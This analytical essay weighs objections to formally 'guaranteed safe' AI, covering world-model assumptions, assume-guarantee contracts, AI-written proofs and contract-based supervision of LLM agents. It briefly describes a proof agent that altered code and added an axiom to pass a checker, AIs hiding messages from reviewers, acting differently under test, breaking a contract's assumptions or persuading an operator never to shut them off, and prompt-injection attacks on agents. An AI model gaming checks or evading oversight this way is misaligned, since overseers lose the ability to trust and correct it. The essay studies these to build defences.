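Critics also apply a higher standard because of the name. The supporter who would keep highly capable chatbots away from the public conceded that a malicious AI might hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, even if it had proved that the design met the safety specification. The supporter expected a training method that penalises needless complexity to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level", and hoped to fund an experiment on it. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out. The critic expected more assurance from something called "Guaranteed safe", and said this sounded more like "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe".

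Here the critic has understood the proposal correctly. A proof would show that the design meets its specification, but the protection against hidden messages would depend on an expectation about training and an experiment that nobody had yet run. Calling the whole arrangement "guaranteed" implies that this protection is proven too.

| Kind of objection | What the critic claims | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
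| Misreading | Most advocates expect to prove failure rates of 0% (Dickson) | Wrong about Dalrymple and colleagues, who ask for quantitative bounds; close to the wording of Tegmark and Omohundro |
| Misreading | A proof about a virus needs a simulation of the whole body (Dickson) | A conservative test can rule out danger with much less detail |
| Misreading, if literal | Monitoring is pointless once there is a guarantee (Hatfield-Dodds) | A monitor can check the conditions on which the guarantee depends |
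| Wording | "Guaranteed safe" is a misnomer (a supporter) | Fair, because the name leaves out the conditions |
| Wording | Advocates argue for rigour everywhere but offer it in closed domains (Hatfield-Dodds) | Fair, though the narrow uses may still work |
| Assumptions | Bounds strong enough to stop an attacker are out of reach (Dickson) | Plausible for broad questions about harm, weaker for narrow ones |
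| Assumptions | Sound models of the systems that matter would be too loose to prove anything useful (Hatfield-Dodds) | Open; only working examples could settle it |
| Assumptions | Engineering rules may fail when a hostile AI does the designing (a commenter) | Omohundro largely agrees, and wants stronger proofs |

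## The objection that stating assumptions only moves the problem

A critic can understand that a guarantee is conditional and still doubt that it is worth much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that anyone who proves an AI safe relative to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches the real world. "You haven't actually solved the problem," he said, "you've just moved it around a bit." He said that he likes formal verification and wants it among the methods people use, but would rather they spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

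This relocation objection has three premises:

1. A guarantee applies only if its assumptions are true.
2. For a general AI system, the assumptions are as hard to establish as safety itself. They include that the world model is accurate, that the safety specification captures harm, and that people behave as the model allows.
3. Writing an assumption down is no evidence that it is true.

If all three are right, a proof adds little. Let p be the probability that the assumptions are true, and q the probability, before anyone has a proof, that the system stays safe if they are. A proof raises q to 1, which raises the overall probability of safety by p(1 − q). If q is 70%, the gain is 28.5 percentage points when p is 95%, but only 6 points when p is 20%. Writing the assumptions down does not raise p, so most of the argument is about how high p is and whether anyone can find out.

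### A proof compares two descriptions

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers hadn't foreseen. People at an informal threat-assessment conference decided an attack was unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Brian Cantwell Smith tells the story in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, and asks whether a proof of correctness would have helped.

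Smith argues that a proof of correctness shows only that a program is compatible with its specification, which he would call "relative consistency". Both are written in terms of the same model of the world, so if the model leaves out the moon, the program and the specification do too, and the proof still succeeds. He writes that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody has one of how models relate to the world.

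The specification can also fail to capture what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number C under the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". For 14 the author expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, with a valid proof that they meet the specification. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

Dickson likewise argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He adds that even if a DNA synthesis machine came with a valid proof of safety, its owner would still have to know that the machine on the bench matched the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden backdoor. He expects that checking this would take intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann answers that cryptography could tie a proof to a particular system, but she grants that people would also have to trust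 the hardware.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in a 2020 column that she had examined hundreds of accidents involving software over forty years. She found none in which a program had wrongly implemented complete and safe requirements; the requirements themselves were at fault. Standard formal verification compares a program with its requirements, so in her view it would have prevented none of these accidents, and moving the comparison up a level "only shifts the problem". Her evidence doesn't cover computer break-ins, where attackers routinely exploit programming errors that a proof could rule out.

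Advocates accept that a guarantee applies only if its assumptions are true. Smith pointed out that simulations have the same limit, because a simulation also runs on a model and can't show whether that model fits the world. He thought only experience in real use could show that. This limit was one of his worries about the "Star Wars" missile defence system, which nobody could try in real use without a nuclear war.

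### How hard the assumptions are to establish

Ammann's reply is that a sound overapproximation needn't be exact. A worked version of her temperature example shows how much this can help.

Suppose an AI controls the heater in a tank of liquid that has to stay below 50°C. The heater delivers at most 300 W, the room is never warmer than 35°C, and the tank loses at least 25 W for every degree it is warmer than the room. At 47°C the tank is at least 12 degrees warmer than the room, so it loses at least 12 × 25 = 300 W, which is all the heater can supply. A tank that starts below 47°C therefore never gets hotter than 47°C.

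The proof covers everything the AI could do with the heater and any weather that keeps the room below 35°C, so nobody has to predict either. Its remaining assumptions are three limits and a starting temperature, all of which an engineer can check with ordinary instruments. Checking these assumptions is clearly easier than establishing safety by trying every way of running the heater.

But suppose the engineer worries about dust on the cooling fins and will vouch for only 15 W per degree. The limit rises to 35 + 300/15 = 55°C, and the model can no longer be used to prove that the tank stays below 50°C. Wider bounds make a model easier to believe but weaken its guarantee. For some systems there may be no bounds that are both believable and useful, which is what Hatfield-Dodds expects.

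Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs to the simulation worked well enough. As she says, this model has no certified error bound. The example therefore shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can be sound.

Her reply is much weaker when an AI deals with people. One commenter asked her how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model lets the operator of a power station do anything, it is vacuous. If the designers exclude some responses, they need evidence that no message from the AI would produce those responses.

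Smith made much the same distinction in 1985. He thought modelling was most likely to succeed in "systematic domains" such as warehouse inventories and flight paths, and much less likely to in negotiation or teaching. Phone companies can model telephone connections, he wrote, but not what people say to each other. Ammann's list of suitable uses, which includes electrical grids and excludes chatbots, fits this division. So the claim that the assumptions are as hard to establish as safety itself is plausible for a general-purpose assistant but wrong for the tank, and advocates can answer it only by limiting their guarantees to narrower systems.

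Designers can also build a system so that its assumptions are easy to check. Leveson's column accused a National Academies report of putting the design first and the requirements later. Jackson, Millett and colleagues, who edited the report, replied that it recommends the opposite. They wrote that safety needs a reasoned argument, and that designers who have that argument in mind from the start can make it more credible and cheaper to produce. Leveson reread the report and apologised. For the tank, this might mean fitting a fuse to the heater so that the 300 W limit no longer depends on any software.

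### What writing an assumption down achieves

Writing down the assumptions that the tank loses at least 25 W per degree and that the room stays at or below 35°C gives an engineer no more evidence for them. But it lets a colleague measure the heat loss, or object that the room gets hotter than that in August. Ammann counts this as an advantage over Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles, because it isn't entirely clear how those principles translate into behaviour.

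Trying to prove something can also expose unstated assumptions, as Smith granted. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a detailed formal model of a processor. They found that xv6 relied on a memory-management feature that it never switched on. Its developers had tested it only on an emulator where the feature is on by default, but the official processor specification has it off by default. On hardware that follows the specification, xv6 could not have handled the interruptions caused by the feature being off.

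Another proof attempt failed because of an error in the processor model. In the model, one processor could accidentally restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted, which the model's developers agreed was a fault. Proof attempts catch only some modelling errors. This one blocked the proof because it added a dangerous behaviour to the model. When a model omits a dangerous behaviour of the real hardware, as a purely digital model omits Rowhammer, the omission does not stop the proof.

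Ammann also answers that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world. Someone who tests an AI assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the AI doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Even threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers, requires assumptions about what an attacker can do.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects guarantees merely because they have conditions, but it doesn't show that a guarantee's conditions are as likely to be true as those of a good programme of tests. A test runs the real AI, so it can reveal behaviour that was missing from everyone's model. Ammann claims only that it isn't clear whether her approach needs more assumptions than the others, or more contentious ones.

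### Assumptions under pressure

An assumption that is nearly true may still fail when a capable AI optimises against it, even if the AI isn't hostile. Suppose the tank really loses only 19 W per degree. A cautious operator who runs the heater at 100 W will never take the tank much above 40°C, so the mistake does no harm. An AI told to heat the tank as fast as the proof allows will run the heater at 300 W, and on a hot day the tank can reach nearly 51°C. By seeking the best result the proof permits, the AI chooses the heater setting at which the model's error matters most.

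A hostile AI could go further and block the cooling fins, which would make the assumption false. Some contracts between components count as satisfied when a component breaks the assumption. Advocates can correctly reply that their proof covers every action within the model, which no set of tests does. But this coverage gives a hostile AI a reason to look for actions outside the model.

A list of assumptions also cannot include what nobody thought of. Smith asks his readers to imagine a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 W and have a volume of half a cubic metre. The buyer would still be unhappy with a cold plastic bag that met these terms, or with a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when opened. A customer might also put a toaster inside the refrigerator, or complain that the refrigerator doesn't work in outer space.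 Smith concludes that written specifications always depend on common sense. The rest of the moonrise story supports him. After people had recognised the problem, an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

A proof checker exposes some assumptions, because it rejects any step that needs an unstated premise and can list the axioms behind a finished theorem. But an assumption can also be buried in the theorem's statement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents proved a theorem about a file system surviving crashes that assumed every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The theorem therefore didn't require any data from before the crash to survive. An agent had recorded this among many irrelevant details in a long design document, and the two researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

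### When moving the problem is progress

Leveson is sceptical of formal verification, but in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) she recommends listing the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and checking them for as long as it operates. She took the idea from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Engineers use "shaping actions" to keep an assumption true, such as adding a drying agent to prevent corrosion in a tank, and "hedging actions" to prepare in case it fails.

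She asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely that is, because estimates of likelihood have a poor record. Engineers assumed that the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries would have one dangerous event in 10 million flight hours. Two happened in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Anyone who puts a number on p in the calculation above should expect errors of this kind.

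Moving a safety problem into an assumption is therefore progress only for some assumptions, and the arguments so far suggest four tests.

**The assumption should be easier to check than the original claim.** The tank example easily meets this test. The case of xv6 is closer. A program checks the proof, so nobody has to read its roughly 1.6 million lines. But to know exactly what the main theorem means, a reader needs some 4,600 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines, while the kernel itself has only 6,657 lines. The effort can still be worthwhile, because many projects can use the same processor model and share the work of checking it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also compared their version of the model with results from existing implementations.

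**An assumption should not depend on the AI's motives.** The tank loses heat at the same rate whatever the AI is trying to do, provided the AI can't reach the cooling fins. The assumption that the AI reports its plans honestly does depend on its motives, because the AI can lie whenever that helps it.

People should be able to see when an assumption is failing. If a tank is assumed to stay below 50°C, a thermometer shows when it passes 47°C, while there is still time to switch off the heater. But if an AI is slowly manipulating its users, they may notice nothing.

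**Someone should be answerable for each assumption.** In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. People had noticed that the plant's safety assumptions were failing, but nobody was required to act. According to Leveson, an audit two years before had found that many of the safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and the owner, Union Carbide, didn't make sure the faults were corrected. When staff switched off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, the plant also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so it could no longer give an early warning.

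| Assumption | Easier to check than safety? | Independent of the AI's motives? | Fails visibly? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank's heater delivers at most 300 W | Yes, with a meter | Yes, if the AI can't reach the fuse | Yes | The plant's engineer |
| A list of approved DNA sequences contains nothing harmful | Partly, since experts can review each entry | Yes, if the AI had no part in writing it | Perhaps only after someone is harmed | The board that approved it |
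| No message under a certain length can manipulate the operator | No | No | Often not | Nobody obvious |
| The AI behaves in use as it did in tests | No | No | Not if the AI hides the difference | The developer |

The last of these is an assumption behind testing, so the tests can count against other methods as well as against proofs. They can't be applied to an assumption that nobody has listed. The only protection if such an assumption fails is a precaution that works whatever has gone wrong. At Thule, that precaution was a group of people who knew things that weren't in the model and had time to discuss them. Smith feared that newer systems would allow only seconds for discussion.

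### Cheap proofs

Until recently, proofs about real software took so much work that few people had to consider what came after them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of the seL4 kernel, which had 8,700 lines of C code and a proof that took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

The xv6 proof took Kaashoek and Zeldovich 102 days, including the time to develop their method, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the virtual machines. Even if both worked on it every day, that is a little over half a person-year. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things, and the xv6 theorems don't establish that one program can't leak data to another. But the human labour has clearly fallen by more than a factor of ten.

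Other projects also support this. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded every time on seven hard proofs that would each have taken a person hours, at about two-fifths of the cost of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that an AI turned two proofs from research papers into machine-checked proofs of about 2,000 lines each, for about $140 apiece.

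In the most famous example, OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026 and published a machine-checked proof along with the 166-page paper. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising the paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI needed 17. Cook calls this a cost reduction of four orders of magnitude, but it compares human labour with the running time of a great many computers. A reader put the computing bill at one or two million dollars, about the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, which would make the saving a little more than tenfold.

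Language models are well suited to this work because the checker rejects their wrong guesses at a proof. But as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, the checker can't catch a mistake in the specification. An agent can also get a proof past the checker by changing what it has to prove. One of the xv6 agents, stuck on a bug it hadn't recognised, altered the operating system's code and added a new axiom. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* also warns of unsound assumptions and weakened goals, and calls for careful human review of every theorem's statement.

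*SWE-Proof* (2026) measures how much the specification matters when AI agents repair real software. When the agents wrote their own specifications and proved that their repairs met them, they did no better than without proofs. With a correct specification from the researchers, their success rate rose from 85% to between 94% and 96%. The specification also showed the agents which part of the program to repair, but their success rate was still almost seven percentage points higher with it than with that information alone.

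AI can also help people check specifications. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) have one model translate a formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model judge whether the translation matches the request. This can reveal that a proof covers less than its author wanted. The check still depends on the request expressing what the author wants, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) likewise concludes that in AI-written mathematics, the human's remaining job is to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem.

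Proofs that take little effort to produce make that job somewhat easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough specification that they expected to fail, because they could see what to fix from where the proof failed. Ammann hopes that AI will help with world models in a similar way, for instance by finding surprising consequences of a draft. She doesn't want AI to write the models unaided, since a misaligned AI could put its own errors into them.

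The effort needed to produce proofs was once a strong practical objection to formal guarantees. It now matters much less, and the remaining dispute is over whether the assumptions are true. Mathematicians mostly don't have to answer that question. The Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations, and it would hold even if no real fluid obeyed them. But an engineer who uses the same equations to show that a pipeline is safe still has to find out how well they describe the fluid in it.

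## How assume-guarantee contracts state conditions, and what they leave open

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its environment and what it delivers if those needs are met. Large systems contain parts from many suppliers, and one supplier often assumes something that another must deliver. Engineers use these contracts to work out which assumptions are met by other components and which remain as assumptions of the finished system.

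In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) explain why industry wants these contracts. Carmakers buy parts from firms with different design methods and hardware, and problems often appear only when someone puts the parts together. In market-research figures from 2008 reprinted in the paper, integration and testing was the most frequently delayed task in the car industry, at 63%. Benveniste and colleagues blame many failures on specifications that leave out the conditions of use, such as how often a neighbouring part breaks down. If suppliers have to write these conditions down, a carmaker can find a mismatch before anyone builds anything.

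### What a contract requires

A *behaviour* here is a complete record of one possible run, with the value of every relevant variable from start to finish. A contract (A, G) consists of two sets of behaviours. In A the environment does what the component needs, and in G the component delivers what it should. If M is the set of behaviours the component can show, the component satisfies the contract when

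M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A contains every behaviour outside A. Each behaviour of the component must either meet the guarantee or occur where the assumption is false. If a supplier guarantees that its brakes will stop a car on a dry road, they break the contract only when the road is dry and the car doesn't stop. On ice, they satisfy it whatever happens.

Failures outside A don't count, so adding all of ¬A to G doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. A contract with this addition is *saturated*, and the rules below apply to saturated contracts.

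Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, give the rule for replacing one contract with another. A contract (A′, G′) *refines* (A, G) if

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose a car's brakes need an obstacle to be at least 50 m away when the sensors detect it. If a new braking system needs only 45 m and offers the same guarantee, its contract refines the old one, so the carmaker can fit it without re-examining the rest of the car. A system that needs 55 m doesn't meet the old contract, and though it might still be safe in a car whose sensors always detect obstacles at 60 m, somebody would have to check.

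### Two contracts for one car

The car from the earlier example can be split into two components, a perception system and a braking system. The perception system is guaranteed to detect an obstacle from at least 60 m away if visibility is at least 80 m. The braking system is guaranteed to stop the car in time if the obstacle is detected from at least 50 m away and the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more.

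The guarantee of the whole car is that both components keep theirs, G = G₁ ∩ G₂. To find its assumption, Benveniste and colleagues look for the largest set A that meets two conditions:

A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂.

In other words, the assumption about the outside world, together with what each component delivers, has to give the other component everything it needs. The solution is

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

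For the car, A₁ ∩ A₂ contains three conditions: visibility of at least 80 m, detection at 50 m or more, and deceleration of at least 6 m/s². If visibility is at least 80 m, the perception system provides detection at 60 m, which is more than the required 50 m, so the detection condition can be dropped.

| Condition | Which component needs it? | Who provides it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 50 m or more | Braking | Perception, with 10 m to spare |
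| Visibility of at least 80 m | Perception | Neither component, so the car assumes it |
| Deceleration of at least 6 m/s² | Braking | Neither component, so the car assumes it |

The other part of the formula, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), adds behaviours in which a component breaks its own contract, for example when the sensors miss an obstacle in clear air. These never occur if both components satisfy their contracts, so including them does no harm and keeps the assumption as weak as possible. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the resulting contract as the strongest that a system satisfies if each of its components satisfies its own.

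This partly answers the relocation objection. The perception supplier has to establish the assumption about detection and can test its sensors to do so, so that assumption has not just been moved elsewhere. But the assumptions about visibility and grip are now conditions on the system's environment, which no supplier guarantees. If visibility is only 70 m and the car hits something, both suppliers may have satisfied their contracts. The carmaker could add a component that slows the car in fog, but it would need its own assumption about how well that component measures visibility.

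The calculation also covers only the conditions written down. The braking contract doesn't state that the car travels at 20 m/s or that the obstacle is stationary. Detection at 60 m is too late for the approaching obstacle in the earlier example, but the composition doesn't show this.

The two suppliers may mean different things by "detection." Suppose the perception supplier counts an obstacle as detected at the first suspicious reading, but the brakes wait one second for confirmation. By then the car has covered 20 m and has only 40 m left, less than the 43.3 m it needs to stop. The formula can't show the problem because it has only one variable for detection.

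### Components that depend on each other

The car's brakes depend on its sensors, but not the reverse. The logic is harder when two components depend on each other. Suppose two warehouse robots share a floor, and each guarantees to stay in its own half as long as the other does. Both could still stray, because then both assumptions would be false and, on the definition above, neither robot would have broken its contract. Under the composition formula, the combined contract still assumes that at least one robot stays in its half, which neither individual contract guarantees.

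Early methods in computer science described an ordinary program by a condition that must be true before it runs and another that is true afterwards. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) used a similar pair of conditions for each program in a network whose members communicate only by messages. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) proved safety properties by induction on the number of messages sent. Abadi and Lamport (1993) stated a general principle for combining components in *Composing Specifications*, and acknowledged that its reasoning is circular and not always valid.

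*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small programs to show when assume-guarantee reasoning works. The variables c and d both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Each program can guarantee that its own variable is always 0 if the other variable is always 0, and together they do keep both at 0. Each can also guarantee that its variable eventually becomes 1 if the other eventually does, but when the programs run together, both variables stay at 0.

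"Always 0" is a *safety property*, which means that any violation happens at a particular moment. If each program keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other keeps its own, induction over time shows that both guarantees hold:

1. Both guarantees hold at the start.
2. If both have held up to step n, then each program's assumption has held up to step n, so each guarantee also holds at step n + 1.
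3. Both guarantees therefore hold at every step.

"Eventually 1" is a *liveness property*, so it cannot fail at any particular moment. After a million zeros, a 1 could still come next. The argument therefore has no first violation to rule out, and each program can wait for the other forever.

The extra step is essential because without it, a component can break its guarantee first, provided its environment breaks the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport's earlier contracts, written as a plain "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", allowed this. Under the stricter rule, the first warehouse robot to stray breaks its contract. If both stray at the same step, both break their contracts, because each robot's assumption still held one step earlier.

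A deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property. Suppose each variable has to reach 1 within five steps. The copying programs then no longer satisfy their contracts, because each has to reach 1 by the fifth step if the other isn't late before then. An engineer can find this fault by examining one program alone. For the same reason, a contract requiring an AI agent to hand back control "within ten seconds" is easier to combine with others than one requiring it to do so "eventually".

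Circular contracts can also be useful. Abadi and Lamport describe two programs that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One subtracts b from a while a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b while b is larger. Starting from 12 and 8, they reach 4 and 4. If the first program copies b before subtracting, it is correct only if b doesn't change between the two steps. The second program changes b only when b is larger, so it keeps that assumption true. The first program likewise keeps the second's assumption about a true. Each assumption is much simpler than a full description of the other program.

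Abadi and Lamport also write that no component will behave as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, and give the example of a circuit that receives a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. Many variants of the theory followed. Benveniste and colleagues' 2018 book brings them together by treating a contract as a set of acceptable components and a set of environments in which they have to work.

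### A contract that anything satisfies

If the assumption can never be true, A is empty and G ∪ ¬A contains every possible behaviour. Any component then satisfies the contract, including one that does nothing or one that causes harm. This follows from the definition, not from a fault in a particular tool. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) likewise counts a state as satisfying a contract whenever the assumption excludes it.

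Engineers can accidentally create an impossible assumption by combining contracts. Suppose a car's night-time obstacle detector works only with the headlights on full beam, while a camera that tracks oncoming traffic needs them dipped. Each assumption is reasonable, but they can't both be true at once. A proof that the combined system is safe whenever both are true would be valid, but it would never apply to the car in use.

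Benveniste and colleagues call a contract *compatible* if at least one environment meets its assumption. A combined contract may meet this definition even when its components' assumptions can't all be true together. In the headlight example, A₁ ∩ A₂ is empty, but the combined assumption A may not be, because the composition formula also adds the behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee. An engineer should therefore look for a run in which all the assumptions are true and all the components keep their guarantees.

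Even that check shows only that the assumptions can be true, not how often they are. The contract for a car that needs 80 m of visibility is compatible, but its guarantee will often not apply in a valley that is foggy most mornings. Finding out how often it does apply there requires weather records.

### Satisfying a contract by making its assumption false

Suppose a robot's contract requires it to keep delivering parcels, on the assumption that a door keeps opening. If the robot parks against the door, the door can no longer open. The assumption is then false, and the robot satisfies its contract without delivering anything.

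Software that designs controllers automatically does this. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested a tool called slugs, which takes an assumption and a guarantee and searches for a strategy that satisfies "if the assumption, then the guarantee". They had it design a controller for a robot in a maze of three columns and two rows, whose walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. The guarantee is that the robot keeps visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that a second robot, which the controller doesn't control, keeps visiting the other two corners. Neither robot can enter an occupied cell.

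A sensible robot waits for the other to clear the middle and then crosses. The strategy that slugs produces waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then occupies the lower left corner forever. The other robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit anything.

Requiring a guarantee to last one step longer than the assumption doesn't stop a component from satisfying its contract by breaking the assumption. In the maze, the assumption and the guarantee are both liveness properties, so neither fails at any particular moment. With safety properties, the rule only stops a component from breaking its guarantee first. An AI that blocks the cooling fins of a heated tank and then lets the tank overheat breaks the assumption before the guarantee, so it still satisfies the stricter contract.

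Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that they call *non-conflictingness*. Let L(f) be all the infinite runs that can occur under a strategy f, L(A) all the runs in which the assumption is true, and pfx the set of their finite beginnings. They require

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A)).

This means that at every point in a run, the run can still continue in a way that makes the assumption true. The door may stay shut, but the robot must never make it impossible for the door to open. Whether a strategy meets this requirement depends partly on moves that were available but not made, so an engineer has to examine the strategy itself rather than a log of one run.

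The standard algorithm repeatedly enlarges and shrinks sets of states, in three nested loops, to find the states from which the robot can win. It does not distinguish states from which the robot can reach its goal from states from which it can only keep the other robot from reaching its goal. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth loop that separates the two. They prove that the worst-case running time of the main version of their algorithm grows no faster with the size of the problem than that of the standard one.

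In practice their algorithm was slower. In a maze with 20 rows, it took 201 seconds and produced a strategy with 5,799 states, while the standard method took 21 seconds and produced one with 64. But the standard method's strategy blocked the other robot in all five of the original mazes they tested, so its speed was useless. When they let the other robot move two steps at a time and jump over the first, blocking became impossible. In a maze of the same size, the standard method's strategy then had 3,926 states and the new one's had 6,000. Much of the standard method's apparent efficiency had come from blocking. Blocking takes far less planning than doing the job, so a search that favours simple strategies is likely to find it.

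Alignment researchers worry that AI agents will influence the people and systems around them when doing so makes a task easier, for instance by weakening the oversight that a safety argument depends on. The maze example shows that such behaviour can arise without hostility, because Slugs has no goals of its own and its blocking strategy satisfies the formula its users gave it.

The match is only partial, though, because the robot's whole task in the maze is to satisfy a conditional statement, so it can complete the task by making the condition false. An AI whose goal is to deliver the parcels gains nothing by blocking the door. It has a reason to break an assumption only if doing so helps with something else it is trying to do, as when blocking the fins makes a tank heat up faster.

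Non-conflictingness also requires only that an outcome remain possible. If an AI persuades its operator never to press the off switch, the operator could still press it, so the AI may meet the requirement. Majumdar and colleagues describe a related limit in their example. Their method assumes a "maximally flexible" environment, but the other robot might have to return to a corner to recharge before continuing. The new strategy can then still block it, because the model doesn't include the battery. The method also needs a complete list of states and moves, which engineers can write for a small maze but not for a conversation.

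### Contracts for the tool calls of AI agents

It is much easier to list the actions an AI agent can take through software tools than the things it might write to a person. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use this fact in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* to supervise agents built on language models. Their program, ContrAgent, intercepts each tool call and checks it against a library of contracts before the tool runs.

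The contracts consist of simple tests that check, for example, which tool the agent is calling, how large a payment is, or whether the user has a certain permission. Temporal operators like "always" and "until" combine the tests into rules about the whole sequence of calls. One example requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If an agent has approval but tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and can return the reason to the agent. A language model helps write the contracts from policy documents, and people review them, but the checking doesn't use a language model.

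Under the basic definition of a contract, a component doesn't have to meet its guarantee if its assumption is false. ContrAgent goes further by reporting failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees. It can also withhold a tool's reply that violates an assumption, although it can't undo what the tool has already done. Xiao and colleagues also test whether all the assumptions and guarantees in a library can be true together, which would expose a conflict like the one over the headlights.

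In assume-guarantee contracts, assumptions can mention only what the environment decides, such as users' input, permissions and the results of tools. An agent therefore can't make an assumption false simply by choosing a different call. But it may still influence the result of a later call. For example, an agent that edits a file and then reads it has largely determined what the environment returns.

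The main live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it or its safeguard refused. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
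| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The contracts made the agent much safer with almost no loss of useful work, while the other safeguards blocked many permitted tasks. With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% under the prompt but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent, because ContrAgent's checks don't depend on the agent's model. Task success with ContrAgent fell to 68% because the weaker agent was worse at the tasks.

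The contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, where they caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential test by hand so that it was always right, the figure rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the contracts missed the remaining runs because no rule covered them.

They also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a search result for the agent to read. ContrAgent's rules block a call with side effects if its target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a tool's output and isn't one the task legitimately needs. Across 22 models, this cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's task descriptions, and in real use somebody would have to supply it.

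For GPT-4o, the same rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%. A filter based on a language model cut it to 6.84% and left the agent just as useful, but took roughly 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for the rules. Xiao and colleagues also report 0.79% for contracts they derived from the recorded attacks, but they acknowledge that this is little evidence about new attacks, because they tested the contracts on the same attacks.

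Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. They either distracted the agent or made it give the attacker's answer in its reply to the user. The other 18% led the agent to make a harmful call with values that looked legitimate. In all these cases, the agent could satisfy every contract while doing what the attacker wanted.

A contract can also be stricter than its author needs. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area. When Xiao and colleagues also required it to follow the written policy every time, the figure was 0% in all three areas. Almost all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. The checker applied the policy correctly both times, but only the people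 responsible for the policy can say whether that rule matters for safety.

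## Whether published guarantees state their assumptions, and what happened when assumptions failed

Supporters of formal guarantees say that critics overlook conditions the field states openly, and anyone can check this by reading the papers. Engineers who write assume-guarantee contracts must state their assumptions, but researchers who publish theorems may leave readers to work out some of the conditions.

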